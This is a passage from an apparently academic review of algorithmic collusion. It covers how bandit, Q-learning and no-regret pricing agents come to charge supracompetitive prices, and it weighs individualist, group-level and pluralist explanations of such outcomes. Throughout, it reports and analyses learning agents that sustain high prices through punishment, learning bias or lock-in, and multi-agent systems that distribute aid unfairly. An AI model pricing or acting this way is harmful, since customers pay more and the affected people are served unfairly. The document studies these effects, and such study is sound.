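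Many algorithms don't estimate demand. A bandit algorithm, for example, records what each action has earned on average and uses those averages to choose its next action. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) studied pairs of bandits that have no information about any rival. The bandits played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by competing whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both compete. The two-seller market becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma if sellers can only charge 5 or 3.75. The table gives a seller's profit per period.

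| Own price | Rival charges 5 | Rival charges 3.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 18.75 |
| 3.75 | 28.1 | 23.4 |

The lower price earns more whatever the rival charges. But a bandit algorithm compares the average earnings of each price, which depend on how often the two sellers choose the same one. If both pick at random, 5 earns 21.9 on average and 3.75 earns 25.8. If they always happen to pick the same price, 5 earns 25 and 3.75 earns 23.4. The higher price has the higher average once the rival matches each price more than about 86% of the time.

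What matters, then, is how random the algorithms are:

- **No randomness.** Two identical deterministic bandits with equivalent histories make the same choice in every later period, so neither ever sees an undercut succeed. Douglas and colleagues prove that such pairs always come to prefer the high price. The result covers a popular family called upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms, which give rarely tried actions a bonus, even if they break ties at random.
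- **Permanent randomness.** If both agents forever choose at random in a fixed share of periods, they never settle on the high price. This is also a proof.
- **Randomness that ends.** If both choose at random for a set time and then commit, the chance of a high price shrinks exponentially as that time gets longer. If randomness fades gradually, simulated pairs can end either way.

When experimentation fades gradually, more of it isn't always better for customers, because an early period in which both agents charge the low price lowers that price's average payoff and can push both toward the high price. As a rule of thumb, the simulations ended in high prices if the gain from matching at the low price, compared with being undercut, was less than a quarter of the gain from matching at the high price. In the table, the ratio of the two gains is 4.7/6.25, or about 0.75, so this pair would probably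 compete.

UCB agents can learn to prefer high prices without being perfectly symmetric. When Douglas and colleagues gave the agents different exploration bonuses, 41.3% of 73,000 simulated games still ended with both agents preferring the high price. When one agent started up to 99 rounds early, 37.7% of 71,000 games did. Noise in demand seems to matter more than asymmetry. In a simulated market with 100 possible prices, UCB agents learned to charge the maximum when demand had no noise, but usually charged much less when it did.

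Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found a mechanism that can survive independent experiments that never stop. Their agents are Q-learners with no memory of past prices, so each has just one estimate per price. In their simplest market, two sellers with no costs charge either 0.5 or 2. The cheaper seller serves everyone, and total sales are 3 minus its price. Both earn 1 if they charge 2, and 0.625 if they charge 0.5. A seller that undercuts earns 1.25 and leaves the other with nothing. The agents then go through a cycle:

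1. Both charge 2. Each occasionally tries 0.5 and earns 1.25, so its estimate for 0.5 creeps upward.
2. One agent's estimate for 0.5 overtakes its estimate for 2, and it switches. The other suddenly earns nothing at 2 and soon switches as well.
3. Both now earn 0.625. The estimate for 0.5 falls fast, because each agent updates it almost every period. The estimate for 2 hardly moves, because neither agent charges 2 often enough to revise it.
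4. The estimate for 0.5 drops below the estimate for 2. Both agents go back to 2 at about the same time and find that it earns 1, as they had estimated.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. In price data it would look like a price war followed by forgiveness, although neither agent is punishing the other. They prove that the coupling occurs in a Prisoner's Dilemma, using a continuous-time approximation in which both agents start with the same estimates. It occurs only if the agents explore less often than a certain threshold. In a version where players invest in a shared pool that grows by 80%, the threshold is about two-thirds of all choices, while most experiments use exploration rates of 10% or less. For agents that start with different estimates, the evidence comes from simulations.

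This seems to contradict Douglas and colleagues' result that permanent randomness prevents collusion. The results probably differ because the bandits in that study average over their whole history, so the averages eventually settle. A Q-learner with a constant learning rate keeps giving weight to recent experience, so its estimates can cycle indefinitely.

The best evidence for coupling is that changing how the agents learn removes it. Suppose each agent updates both estimates every period by calculating what the price it didn't choose would have earned against the rival's actual price. In step 3, the estimate for 2 would then fall toward zero, and the agents would have no reason to go back. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that agents whose estimates all update at the same speed learn the competitive price in this market. The change doesn't affect any payoff, so the incentive to undercut can't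 explain the difference.

Some of these high prices may be temporary. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) treats collusion between Q-learners without memory as something that eventually fails, and studies how long it lasts. Faster learning can either shorten or prolong the collusion. The eventual fall in prices may matter little to customers if it takes years.

### An undercut that nobody tries

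Q-learners that remember the last prices, like those of Calvano and colleagues, can punish price cuts. *Learning to Charge More* shows that they can also reach a stable high price without punishment.

Suppose every cell in both agents' tables starts at zero. The agents explore by a softmax rule, which favours highly rated prices but gives every price some chance. By luck, both charge 5 in every exploratory period. The cell for "charge 5 after both charged 5" is now positive, and the other cells in that row are still zero. When exploration ends, each agent charges the best-rated price in the row, 5, which returns both to the same row. An agent would earn 28.1 by charging 3.75, but both agents rate that price at zero and never try it, so they never correct the rating.

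*Learning to Charge More* proves that such lock-in has a positive probability for any number of firms and any finite list of prices. Its lower bound for that probability counts only the lucky path described above, which becomes very unlikely as exploration gets longer. So the theorem shows that lock-in can happen, but not that it's common. Lock-in can also result from a randomly filled starting table, since the starting numbers alone may decide the outcome.

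The same argument applies to the competitive price, so chance during exploration determines which price the agents settle on. Siegieda's results lacked this kind of explanation, though it doesn't yet show which early prices to change.

*Learning to Charge More* also gives conditions under which the agents' finished tables lead them to punish undercutting. Without such punishment, the high price is generally not an equilibrium, meaning a seller could gain by changing its strategy. Calvano and co-authors later called collusion "genuine" if punishment sustains it and "spurious" if the agents merely failed to find a profitable undercut.

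### High prices without threats or mistakes

In each of these mechanisms, at least one agent has a wrong estimate, so all of them fit the standard economic view that high prices come from either threats or a failure to optimise. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* argues that high prices can also arise without either.

The argument depends on regret, which is how much more an agent would have earned by acting differently, holding the others' actions fixed. A no-regret algorithm has an average regret, compared with the best single price, that shrinks to zero over time. Seller A uses such an algorithm, and seller B then looks for a profitable way to price against it. B may simply draw each price at random from a fixed distribution. B's prices then don't depend on what A does, so they can't contain a threat.

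Suppose a buyer purchases one unit per period from the cheaper of two sellers, A and B, at any price up to 1, and costs are zero. Ordinary competition would push the price close to 0. But suppose B draws its price at random between 0 and 1 each period. If A charges x, it makes the sale with probability 1 − x and earns x(1 − x) on average. A therefore learns to charge 0.5 and earns 0.25 on average. B makes the sale whenever it draws a price below 0.5, and earns 0.125 on average. The buyer pays 0.375 on average.

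The general theorem is that if B does at least as well as it would by pricing at random, both sellers earn a constant fraction of the monopoly revenue. The proofs guarantee only a small fraction, but numerical evidence suggests that the actual fraction is at least 0.74. If A's algorithm meets a stricter standard, under which A could not have gained even by replacing every use of one price with some other price, then B has a lottery that produces a Nash equilibrium with prices near the monopoly level. In this equilibrium, neither seller could gain by switching to a different algorithm.

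The asymmetry between sellers A and B affects prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* proves that when both sellers use common no-regret algorithms that rely on average past profits, prices in this kind of market converge to the competitive level.

Defenders of the incentive view can reasonably reply that A does respond to B, even though B's lottery contains no threat. If B cut its prices for good, A would learn to cut as well, and B would lose the benefit of A's high prices. That is close to punishment, though nobody designed it as one. The case probably supports a mixture of the two views, because B's high prices come from its incentives, which in turn come from how A learns.

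### One market, two explanations

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that both kinds of explanation apply in one simulated financial market. Several informed traders know what an asset is worth and use Q-learning to decide how much to trade. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, other investors respond only to the price, and a market maker sets the price. If the informed traders trade aggressively, the price moves close to the asset's true value and their profits shrink, so colluding means trading cautiously.

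When there was little noise and the price was a poor guide to the asset's value, the Q-learners learned a punishment strategy. They traded cautiously until the price strayed too far from its expected level, and then traded aggressively. Dou and colleagues prove that rational traders could sustain collusion this way under these conditions, but not if noise is high or if the price tracks the asset's value closely.

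The Q-learners still made supracompetitive profits under the conditions where punishment was impossible. The explanation is a bias in how they learn from luck. Suppose an aggressive strategy does badly at first because of unlucky noise. The agent stops using it and so never corrects the low estimate. If the strategy does well because of lucky noise, the agent keeps using it, and the estimate drifts back toward the truth. Undeserved bad reputations last and undeserved good ones don't. Aggressive strategies have more variable profits, so they acquire more of the bad reputations. All the traders share this bias, and all end up trading cautiously. (Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".)

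The two kinds of collusion respond differently to changes in the market:

| Change | Collusion through punishment | Collusion through learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Less noise | Stronger | Weaker |
| More patient agents | Stronger | Little effect |
| Faster forgetting by the algorithm | No simple rule; exploration also matters | Stronger |

These differences let researchers tell which explanation applies without reading the agents' tables. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, profit gains fell when agents discounted the future more heavily, so the test on patience somewhat favours the incentive view there. This is only a hint, since their market was quite different from this one.

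### Whether firms would keep such algorithms

If a high price rests on a wrong estimate, some firm could earn more by undercutting it, and it is unclear why a competent firm would keep software that fails to find the profitable lower price.

Abada and Lambin gave this objection some experimental support. According to *Learning to Charge More*, they attributed apparently collusive outcomes between Q-learners to imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated algorithms. Arnoud den Boer and co-authors doubted that firms would use Q-learning at all, and Baek and colleagues cite them for the finding that simpler pricing methods outperform it. That is a good reason not to treat Q-learners as a model of real pricing software. It is a weaker objection to the learning view as a whole, because fitting a demand line to one's own sales is about as simple as pricing software gets.

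Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, direct the objection at those simple methods. They compare "oblivious" sellers, which leave the rival's price out of their demand estimates, with "informed" sellers, which include it. Demand is linear and noisy, and all sellers add random experiments to their prices. If two oblivious sellers experiment less and less over time, prices can end up near the competitive level, near the monopoly level or in between, depending on chance. This situation isn't stable, because each seller has a reason to experiment more than the other. A seller whose price varies much more than its rival's gets a nearly correct estimate of its own demand, since its experiments outweigh the tendency of the two prices to move together. Once both experiment heavily and permanently, prices become competitive, and both sellers continue to lose profit on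 the experiments. An informed seller avoids that loss and always earns more than an oblivious rival. Wu and Zeevi conclude that being informed is the dominant choice and that the only equilibrium is for all sellers to be informed.

Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, make a similar case about Q-learners. In their model, two designers each choose a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor for an algorithm. With ten values for each, there are 1,000 settings per designer and a million pairs. They ran 40 simulations of each pair, each lasting 40,000 rounds, and counted profits from the first round, so an agent's exploration cost it money. Exactly one pair of settings was an equilibrium, meaning neither designer could do better by changing only their own. Both agents in that pair chose at random about 28% of the time,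 and their noisy prices were only slightly above the competitive level. Carissimo and colleagues infer that steady high prices of the kind Calvano and colleagues found require designers to coordinate their settings, which amounts to explicit collusion.

A firm's choice of algorithm type may also work against collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) reports that UCB algorithms colluded more than Q-learning overall, but a Q-learner with a random starting table was a best response to most of the UCB strategies. A firm facing a UCB rival might therefore prefer a less collusive algorithm.

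There are several good replies to Carissimo and colleagues. The designers in their study could choose only constant exploration rates, so the evidence that fading exploration is a bad choice is less direct than the evidence for their other claims. Their horizon is also short compared with the hundreds of thousands of periods in other experiments, and choosing at random in 28% of periods would presumably be expensive over a longer run. A firm that trains its agent in a simulator also loses no profit from experiments, although Carissimo and colleagues think that exploration without such losses is unrealistic.

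Even a well-designed algorithm can end up with a wrong estimate. *Learning to Charge More* cites the economist Michael Rothschild (1974), who showed that a seller that experiments optimally may still settle on a price that isn't the most profitable, because experiments cost money and at some point it is rational to stop. Similarly, Douglas and colleagues note that the bandit algorithms that provably avoid collusion keep choosing at random forever, which keeps losing money in a stable environment. The algorithms that may collude are therefore better by the usual standards for testing an algorithm on its own.

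Dou and colleagues think traders would stay with simple algorithms even when superior ones are available. If one trader upgraded, the others' strategies would become unprofitable, so they would upgrade too, and everyone's profits would fall. The same reasoning applies to Wu and Zeevi's argument about the two-seller market. They rank two oblivious sellers' profits below the competitive level because they assume that both sellers have ended up experimenting heavily. But if two oblivious sellers have instead settled at a price of 5, they earn 25 each. A seller that then becomes informed earns 28.1 at first. In Wu and Zeevi's model, however, any market with an informed seller converges to the competitive outcome, so its profit eventually falls to 22.2, and a patient firm would prefer not to upgrade.

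This reply works, but it weakens the learning view. A firm that declines to upgrade because its rival would follow is making the same calculation as a firm that declines to undercut because its rival would retaliate. So even if the programs need no foresight, the explanation still depends on the patience of the firms that keep using them and on how those firms expect rivals to react. The reply is also less plausible when there are many sellers, since any one of them could disrupt the arrangement by upgrading.

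Defenders of the learning view don't need this reply if firms choose their algorithms without considering what their rivals will choose. Two sellers may buy the same program from the same supplier and leave its settings alone. Dou and colleagues gave all their traders identical algorithms, and they expect shared suppliers and underlying models to often produce such uniformity in practice. Carissimo and colleagues would call a supplier that tunes both programs for joint profit an orchestrator. But Douglas and colleagues prove that prices can rise together without the supplier intending it, if it sells two competitors the same deterministic program designed for a seller with no rivals.

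## The view that some effects belong to the group

The incentive view and the learning view both explain a high price by the sellers' response rules and interactions. Defenders of group-level explanation usually accept that these facts determine the price, but they think an account of the sellers is not always the best explanation of it, or even an adequate one.

The sociologist Émile Durkheim went further and held that the cause of a social fact lies in earlier social facts, not in the minds of individuals. Few people now want to do without individuals altogether, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences*. *Rescuing Ontological Individualism* describes the more usual position today, which is that there is no society without individuals and that fixing all the facts about individuals also fixes all the social facts, a relation philosophers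 call supervenience. For example, a football club can't turn into a golf club unless something changes in its members' beliefs or relations. But social properties don't correspond one to one with individual ones, so an account of the individuals may still fail to explain what the group does.

### One price, many kinds of seller

A property is multiply realisable if very different arrangements of parts can produce it. Kincaid (1986), in *Reduction, Explanation, and Individualism*, argues that social science doesn't reduce to facts about individuals for much the same reasons that descriptions of mental states don't reduce to physical ones. His examples include revolutions and bureaucracies, which can consist of people with quite different beliefs and relationships. Keith Sawyer makes the same point about churches.

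The argument relies on the philosopher Ernest Nagel's strict standard of reduction. To reduce a law about churches, we would need a bridge law, which pairs the word "church" with a single description of individuals that fits all churches and nothing else. We would then derive the law about churches from laws about individuals. If churches vary enough, the best anyone can write is a list, "people arranged like this, or like that", which may never end.

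Different kinds of sellers can also produce the same collusive price, so no single description of their code fits every case. In the two-seller market, a common price of 5 could come from two sellers that match each other's prices, or from two that punish any cut by returning permanently to 3.33. It could also come from two sellers that misjudge demand because their prices rose together, or from two Q-learners that never tried a lower price.

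This is a good argument against a single law, stated in terms of code, that covers every collusive pair. It doesn't show that any particular price lacks an explanation, because we can still work out each pair's price from its members' rules and their interaction. The argument also depends on Nagel's standard, which has attracted a lot of criticism.

Zahle (2003), in *The individualism-holism debate on intertheoretic reduction and the argument from multiple realization*, argues that the outcome of the debate depends on which descriptions the individualist may use. For example, "a seller that answers a price cut with low prices for long enough to make the cut a loss" describes one seller, and it fits both a program written to punish price cuts and a Q-learner that has learned to punish them. It also supports the general law that a seller facing such a rival has no reason to undercut. So agents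 with very different code may be much alike when described by how they respond to rivals.

The sellers that misjudge demand still don't fit that description, but they are a problem for the group-level law too. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, called multiple realisability part of the conventional wisdom about the mind, then used it to argue against higher-level laws. His example was jade, a name that covers two different minerals. We learn little about one mineral by testing the other, so we should doubt that there are laws about jade as such.

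"Collusion" may be like "jade", which names two different minerals. In the trading market studied by Dou and colleagues, less noise strengthened collusion sustained by punishment but weakened collusion produced by learning bias, so no single law describes how noise affects both. Multiple realisability therefore supports group-level laws only where the differences between members don't affect the outcome. Even there, a sufficiently general description of the members may explain the outcome just as well.

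### Describing a price cut without a market

Lukes makes another argument against reduction by asking what counts as a fact about an individual. He ranks descriptions of people by how much society they presuppose. Brain states and aggression presuppose none, cooperation and power presuppose other people, and saluting and voting presuppose particular institutions.

Descriptions of pricing agents can be ranked in the same way, by how much they presuppose beyond the agent itself. Neither a number in a Q-learner's table nor "repeats whatever has paid well" presupposes a market. "Cooperates" presupposes someone to cooperate with. "Punishes a price cut" presupposes a rival that has lowered its price from an earlier level and customers who might switch.

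Lukes thinks such socially loaded descriptions are often explanations in themselves. He borrows an example from the philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum, in which a Martian watches one man mark a piece of paper that another has handed him through iron bars. Telling the Martian that a bank teller is certifying a withdrawal slip explains what he saw. Mandelbaum argued that nobody can define "bank teller" in purely psychological terms, because the definition depends on "bank", which depends on "legal tender" and "contract", and so on.

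Suppose the Martian now reads a Q-learner's log and sees that the agent charged 3.33 after its own price of 5 and another price of 3.75. He could have predicted the 3.33 from the agent's Q-table, but he wouldn't know that it was a punishment. To know that, he would have to know that the 3.75 was a rival's price and that a low price takes customers away from the rival.

An individualist can supply this information from the demand formula and the record of who observes whom. Lukes would say that this concedes the argument. He complains that Popper and Watkins let "situations" and "inter-relations" into their explanations and still call the doctrine individualism, so that the social facts "have merely been swept under the carpet". His objection to the name is reasonable. But reduction to the members and their interactions openly includes the interactions, so his complaint doesn't apply to it.

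Individualists have also objected that Lukes misdescribes their view. *The Palgrave Handbook of Methodological Individualism* argues that he turns the doctrine into a problem about language, which is not how individualist social scientists understood it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes individualism from atomism, which tries to describe human psychology without reference to society and then deduce what happens when people meet. Hobbes illustrated atomism by asking his readers to imagine men springing up from the earth like mushrooms. An individualist can reject atomism and still insist on explaining social outcomes through what individuals do.

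An untrained Q-learner comes closer than any human does to Hobbes's picture of people who spring up like mushrooms, with no ties to one another. But a language model's reaction to the word "competitor" reflects the society that produced its training text, even when we test the model alone. Lukes's argument is therefore more relevant to language models than to Q-learners.

*Ontological Individualism Reconsidered* makes the more radical claim that facts about individuals don't fix all the social facts. Two matchers that charge 5 illustrate this, if we count only the sellers as individuals. Suppose each seller's sales were 20 − 2 × (own price) + (rival's price), with 20 in place of the earlier 10. The competitive price would then be 6.67, and the same two programs would be selling below it. Whether a price is supracompetitive therefore depends on the customers, and can't be determined from a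 description of the two sellers alone.

The obvious repair is to add the customers, and whatever else matters, to the facts that determine the price. *Ontological Individualism Reconsidered* warns that individualism becomes true only when its defenders weaken it until it amounts to no more than physicalism, the view that everything depends on physical facts. In a simulated market, the equivalent claim, which nobody disputes, is that the whole simulation determines the price.

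### Verdicts that most members reject

The discursive dilemma concerns groups that reach joint judgements. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, illustrates it with a court of three judges. The law requires them to hold a defendant liable if and only if his negligence caused the harm and he had a duty of care towards the victim. They vote as follows:

| Judge | Did he cause the harm? | Did he have a duty of care? | Is he liable? |
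|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly. If the court votes directly on liability, it finds the defendant not liable by two votes to one. If it votes on the two premises and applies the law to the results, it finds him liable. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified the problem in courts, and Pettit extends it to any group that decides for shared reasons. Such a group can follow its majority on every question and risk contradicting itself, or stay consistent and sometimes overrule the majority. Pettit and Christian List have proved a related impossibility theorem.

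A group's decision can even conflict with the view of every member. In another of Pettit's examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a safety measure. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and they can bear the loss. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two, so every premise passes by two votes to one. If the group votes on the premises, it commits itself to a sacrifice that all three employees oppose.

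A group can face the dilemma even if its members never discuss their reasons. If it votes on one question after another, its earlier answers will eventually imply an answer to a new question, and the members may vote against that answer.

Pettit concludes that groups that hold themselves to consistency are subjects in their own right and think quite differently from their members, though he doesn't believe in any collective consciousness.

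The example shows that the court's verdict doesn't depend only on what the judges think about liability. Suppose judge A had voted No on both premises, while the others voted as before. The votes on liability would still be No, No and Yes, but the premise on causation would now fail, so the court would find the defendant not liable instead of liable. This doesn't make the verdict irreducible, because anyone who knows all the votes and the voting procedure can work out what the court will decide.

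AI agents could reproduce this example. Suppose a firm asks three language models whether to raise its price from 3.33 to 5, which it will do only if the rival is likely to follow and demand is likely to hold up. If the models vote like the judges, a vote on these two premises raises the price even though two of the three models would advise against it. A tester who asked each model separately for only its recommendation would predict the wrong price, but one who also asked about the premises and knew how the firm counts votes would predict the right one.

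Treating the court as a single reasoner can also hide how it reached its verdict. Suppose Judge A wants an acquittal and expects the others to vote as in the table. He can get one by voting No on causation, against his real opinion. To explain that verdict, we have to cite what A wanted and how he expected his colleagues to vote, which is an ordinary individualist explanation.

The dilemma doesn't apply directly to two competing sellers, because they never have to answer a question together. Pettit's argument concerns groups with a shared purpose, which he contrasts with mere collections, such as the pedestrians on a street. Colluding sellers may still behave enough like one agent to count as a collective agent, but determining whether they do requires a separate, formal test.

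### How a group-level fact can explain a price

Suppose unemployment rises and crime then rises too. We could explain the rise in crime by listing the people who lost their jobs, ran short of money and turned to crime, or by citing the rise in unemployment. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argue that the shorter explanation gives information that the list leaves out, namely that if those people had not turned to crime, others would have.

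Jackson and Pettit call this a program explanation, by analogy with a computer program that guarantees a result while the circuits physically produce it. *Program Explanation* (2024), a reprint of a 1990 paper, distinguishes properties that produce an effect from properties that are causally relevant to it without producing it. Unemployment doesn't itself produce a theft, but it is causally relevant because it more or less ensures that somebody will steal. *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* uses the idea to argue against the natural assumption that a more detailed explanation is always better.

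Douglas and colleagues' deterministic bandits are a good example of a program explanation in pricing. We could explain why a particular pair came to prefer the high price by listing every choice and every average, but it is more informative to say that the two bandits always choose the same price. Matching pays more at the high price than at the low one, so the pair would have come to prefer the high price even if the early choices had been different. The matching is a fact about the pair, and it has no causal effect on either bandit, since neither has any information about the other.

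Program explanations are not available for every outcome. Whether Siegieda's Q-learners settled at 1/2 or 1/3 depended on the random prices they tried early on. No one has identified a group-level fact that would have made 1/2 almost certain, so we can explain that difference only by listing what the individual learners did.

### Whether the group-level fact does any work

The exclusion argument, which Jaegwon Kim developed for the mind, is the main challenge to group-level causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it briefly: the properties underneath do all the causal work, so the properties that supervene on them do none. For a high price, the steps are roughly these:

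1. The group-level fact, say that the sellers are colluding, depends entirely on the sellers' rules and how they interact.
2. Those rules and interactions are already enough to produce the price.
3. The price doesn't have two separate and complete causes.
4. So the fact that the sellers are colluding doesn't cause the price.

The argument looks especially convincing for a simulated market, because a programmer can trace each price back to the agent's table and the last period's prices, and the code contains no instruction to collude.

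Jackson and Pettit can accept the conclusion, because in their account the group-level fact is relevant without producing anything. A bolder reply is that producing an effect is not what makes something a cause. Christian List and Peter Menzies gave this reply for mental states, using the interventionist idea that a cause is something we could alter to change the effect. List and Kai Spiekermann apply it to social facts. On their account, a property causes an effect if the effect would occur with the property and would not occur without it.

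Their example is the failed climate summit in Copenhagen, which they attribute partly to the presence of too many parties with no common interest. The summit would also have failed with slightly different delegates, so the exact set of delegates made no difference. The causes are the number of parties and the lack of a common interest, because these did make a difference.

To try the same reasoning on a market, suppose four sellers of identical products with no costs split a monopoly profit of M equally each period, so each earns M/4. One seller considers undercutting the others, which would bring in all of M. Each of its three rivals follows the rule of answering a cut by charging zero forever. At a discount factor of 0.95, keeping the price is worth 5M, while a cut earns M once and nothing afterwards, so the seller doesn't cut.

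If one rival's rule were changed so that it never punished, the other two would still bring the price to zero, so the seller would still have no reason to cut. No single rival's rule therefore makes a difference to the outcome, but it does matter that at least one rival punishes, because otherwise the seller could take M in every period. By List and Spiekermann's test, this fact about the group is a cause of the high price and no single rival's rule is. An authority that reprogrammed only one of the three rivals in this way would leave the high price in place.

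This is the strongest form of the reply, but it often supports a weaker conclusion. The difference-making test favours general descriptions over detailed ones, and a general description need not be about the group. Suppose the two sellers in the earlier market punish a price cut by charging 3.33 for three periods. At a discount factor of 0.95, two periods are enough to deter a cut and one is not, so it matters that the punishment lasts at least two periods, but not that it lasts exactly three. That a seller punishes for at least two periods is still a fact about a single seller.

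The reply fails when the outcome depends on details. If different early random prices would have led Siegieda's agents to 1/3 rather than 1/2, those prices made the difference, and a group-level fact that was the same in both runs can't have. List and Menzies accept this consequence. In their account, the cause is at the higher level in some cases and at the lower level in others.

It can also fail when another cause would have produced the same outcome. Dou and colleagues' traders made supracompetitive profits through learning bias in markets where punishment was impossible. If bias would also have kept profits supracompetitive in the markets where the traders did punish, the punishment made no difference to whether profits were supracompetitive, though it may have affected how high they were.

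Someone who thinks that causes must produce their effects won't be persuaded by this. On their view, the programs compute every price, and a difference-making fact is only a useful summary of what the programs would do. But the same objection applies to individual sellers. A Q-learner's table depends on the state of a computer's memory, and the electronics are enough to produce every price. If a sufficient cause at a lower level rules out causes at a higher one, the seller's response rule doesn't cause prices either. An individualist who uses the exclusion argument therefore needs a reason to stop at the level of individuals.

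### What writers on AI societies mean by "irreducible"

Recent writers on large groups of AI agents often sound as if they think some facts about a group can't be reduced to facts about its members. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, write that we can't reliably infer collective behaviour from individual agents alone, and that large populations behave in ways "irreducible to their parts". They quote Durkheim's remark that society is not a mere sum of individuals.

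The evidence that proponents of this view cite supports a weaker claim. It includes experiments in which populations of language models developed shared conventions and strong collective biases although the individual models showed no bias. Tests of the models in isolation therefore failed to predict the group's behaviour, but the experiments leave open whether the models' response rules and the pattern of their interactions would have predicted it.

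Some of their language suggests weak emergence. They mention phase transitions, such as the freezing of water, as phenomena that can't be reduced to individual constituents. But physicists study phase transitions with models that contain only particles and their interactions, although they can't find the transition by examining one particle at a time.

The research that Lee and colleagues propose also fits weak emergence better than strong emergence. They want to build artificial societies with adjustable settings for autonomy and rules, and change those settings to trace the causes of collective behaviour. Nothing that happens in such a model can be strongly emergent, just as nothing in a simulated market can be. Philosophers who defend strong emergence are usually writing about minds. Chalmers argues that consciousness is strongly emergent, and Wilson argues the same about free will. Lee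 and colleagues offer no comparable argument about societies of agents.

Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) make a related claim in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*. They argue that alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend, depends heavily on whether agents are collaborating, pursuing separate goals or competing. In their example, agents for a charity, two governments and a logistics company negotiate how to deliver aid after an earthquake. All of them want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government favours its own citizens, and the company wants to keep costs down. Each agent might serve its client faithfully while the group distributes the aid unfairly. Carichon and colleagues therefore call for simulations and benchmarks that test agents together.

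Lee and colleagues add a minimum size that excludes most research on algorithmic collusion. They don't count two or three agents negotiating prices as a society, because the group is too small for things like community formation or cascading changes of opinion. They also attribute the collective behaviour of rigidly programmed trading systems to the firms that run them. These may be sensible limits for a new field, but tests of agents in isolation can fail in much smaller groups, as they did for pairs of matchers and responders. Population size matters more for weak emergence, because a shortcut that replaces running the simulation is usually harder to find with thousands of agents.

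## The view that the right level depends on the question

Pluralists accept that a group consists only of its members and their relations, but they think the best way to explain what the group does depends on the question. For some questions a model that mentions only the group works better, and for others a model of the members does.

List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, defend this position with examples from ethnic conflict, social networks and international relations. They hold that political events result from what individuals think and do, but that a description of the individuals can miss the property that matters for explaining those events. In their view, a regularity needs a group-level explanation if it is robust, meaning that it would survive changes in how individuals bring it about.

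Two questions about the same market can call for explanations at different levels. Suppose many pairs of sellers run quite different programs but all price as a single owner would. If the cost of each unit rises by 1, they all raise their price from 5 to 5.5, so a model of a single owner explains the rise well. But we may need the history of the individual sellers to explain why one of these pairs reached 5 when a pair outside this group stopped at 4.

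The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the claim that group-level explanations are indispensable from the stronger claim that they sometimes don't need to be backed by an account of the individuals. Pluralists need only the first claim, so they can agree with Coleman that anyone who wants to change the price should look at the sellers.

Zahle (2019), in *Limits to levels in the methodological individualism–holism debate*, doubts that "level" is the right word here, because the usual individualist explanations already span several levels. For example, "She kept her price at 5 because her rival would have punished a cut" mentions a person, a relation and a market. This objection seems right, but it only slightly weakens pluralism. Without levels, we would still choose between models that include different things, and we could still ask which questions each model answers correctly.

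### Studying a group factor by factor

Engineers who build teams of language models face this problem in practice, because they often can't tell why a team does well. In *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticise the field for relying on trial and error and propose studying teams one design factor at a time.

They start with a measure called collaboration gain:

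collaboration gain = team's performance / best performance of a single agent with the same budget

Suppose a team of agents solves 60 problems out of 100, and a single agent solves 40 using a fifth of the computation. If the single agent could also solve 60 with the team's full budget, the gain at equal computation is 60/60, or 1, and the team's advantage came entirely from using more computation.

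Researchers would then change a factor, check whether performance improves, and credit the factor only if the gain is reliably above 1. These factors include the nature of the task, who reports to whom, how the agents communicate, how much they differ and how many there are. Fan and colleagues would also track what happens during a run, such as how widely the agents' answers are spread. They warn that a narrowing spread shows only that the agents increasingly agree, which may happen because they have all dropped some key piece of information.

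Critics from systems theory object that taking a team apart in this way misses emergence. Fan and colleagues reply that biologists study individual genes to understand complex organisms, and that we have to identify the ingredients before we can see how they combine. The reply is stronger than the analogy suggests, because many of their factors, such as who reports to whom, are properties of the team rather than of any individual agent. The programme explains a team by its members and their interaction, which is compatible with weak emergence.

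The procedure is more vulnerable than the principle because it can miss factors that matter only in combination. In the two-seller market, two responders end at a price of 3.33 and earn 44.4 between them. Replacing one of them with a matcher changes neither figure, but replacing both raises the price to 5 and their joint earnings to 50. A researcher who starts with two responders and changes one rule at a time will conclude that matching makes no difference, and will drop it before finding that two matchers keep the price higher.

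Another objection is that the programme will find correlations rather than causes. Fan and colleagues answer that it will supply the data for later causal models. They could have added that deliberately changing one factor while holding the budget fixed is an experiment, and so gives evidence of a cause, at least for that team and task. It is harder to establish whether the result carries over to other teams.

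Collaboration gain also suits some questions better than others. Fan and colleagues' measure is for teams that share a task. For two sellers, the natural single-agent benchmark is one owner who sets both prices and earns 50. No pair can earn more, so perfect collusion has a gain of 1, which Fan and colleagues would class as a failure to collaborate.

### When a group-level model is valid

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) make the pluralist idea precise in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* by using causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully represents a more detailed one.

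Take a detailed model of two sellers and a simple model of one owner. We need a rule for summarising outcomes, say by recording both prices, and a rule for translating changes, so that "both sellers' costs rise by 1" becomes "the owner's cost per unit rises by 1". There are now two ways to predict the effect of the change:

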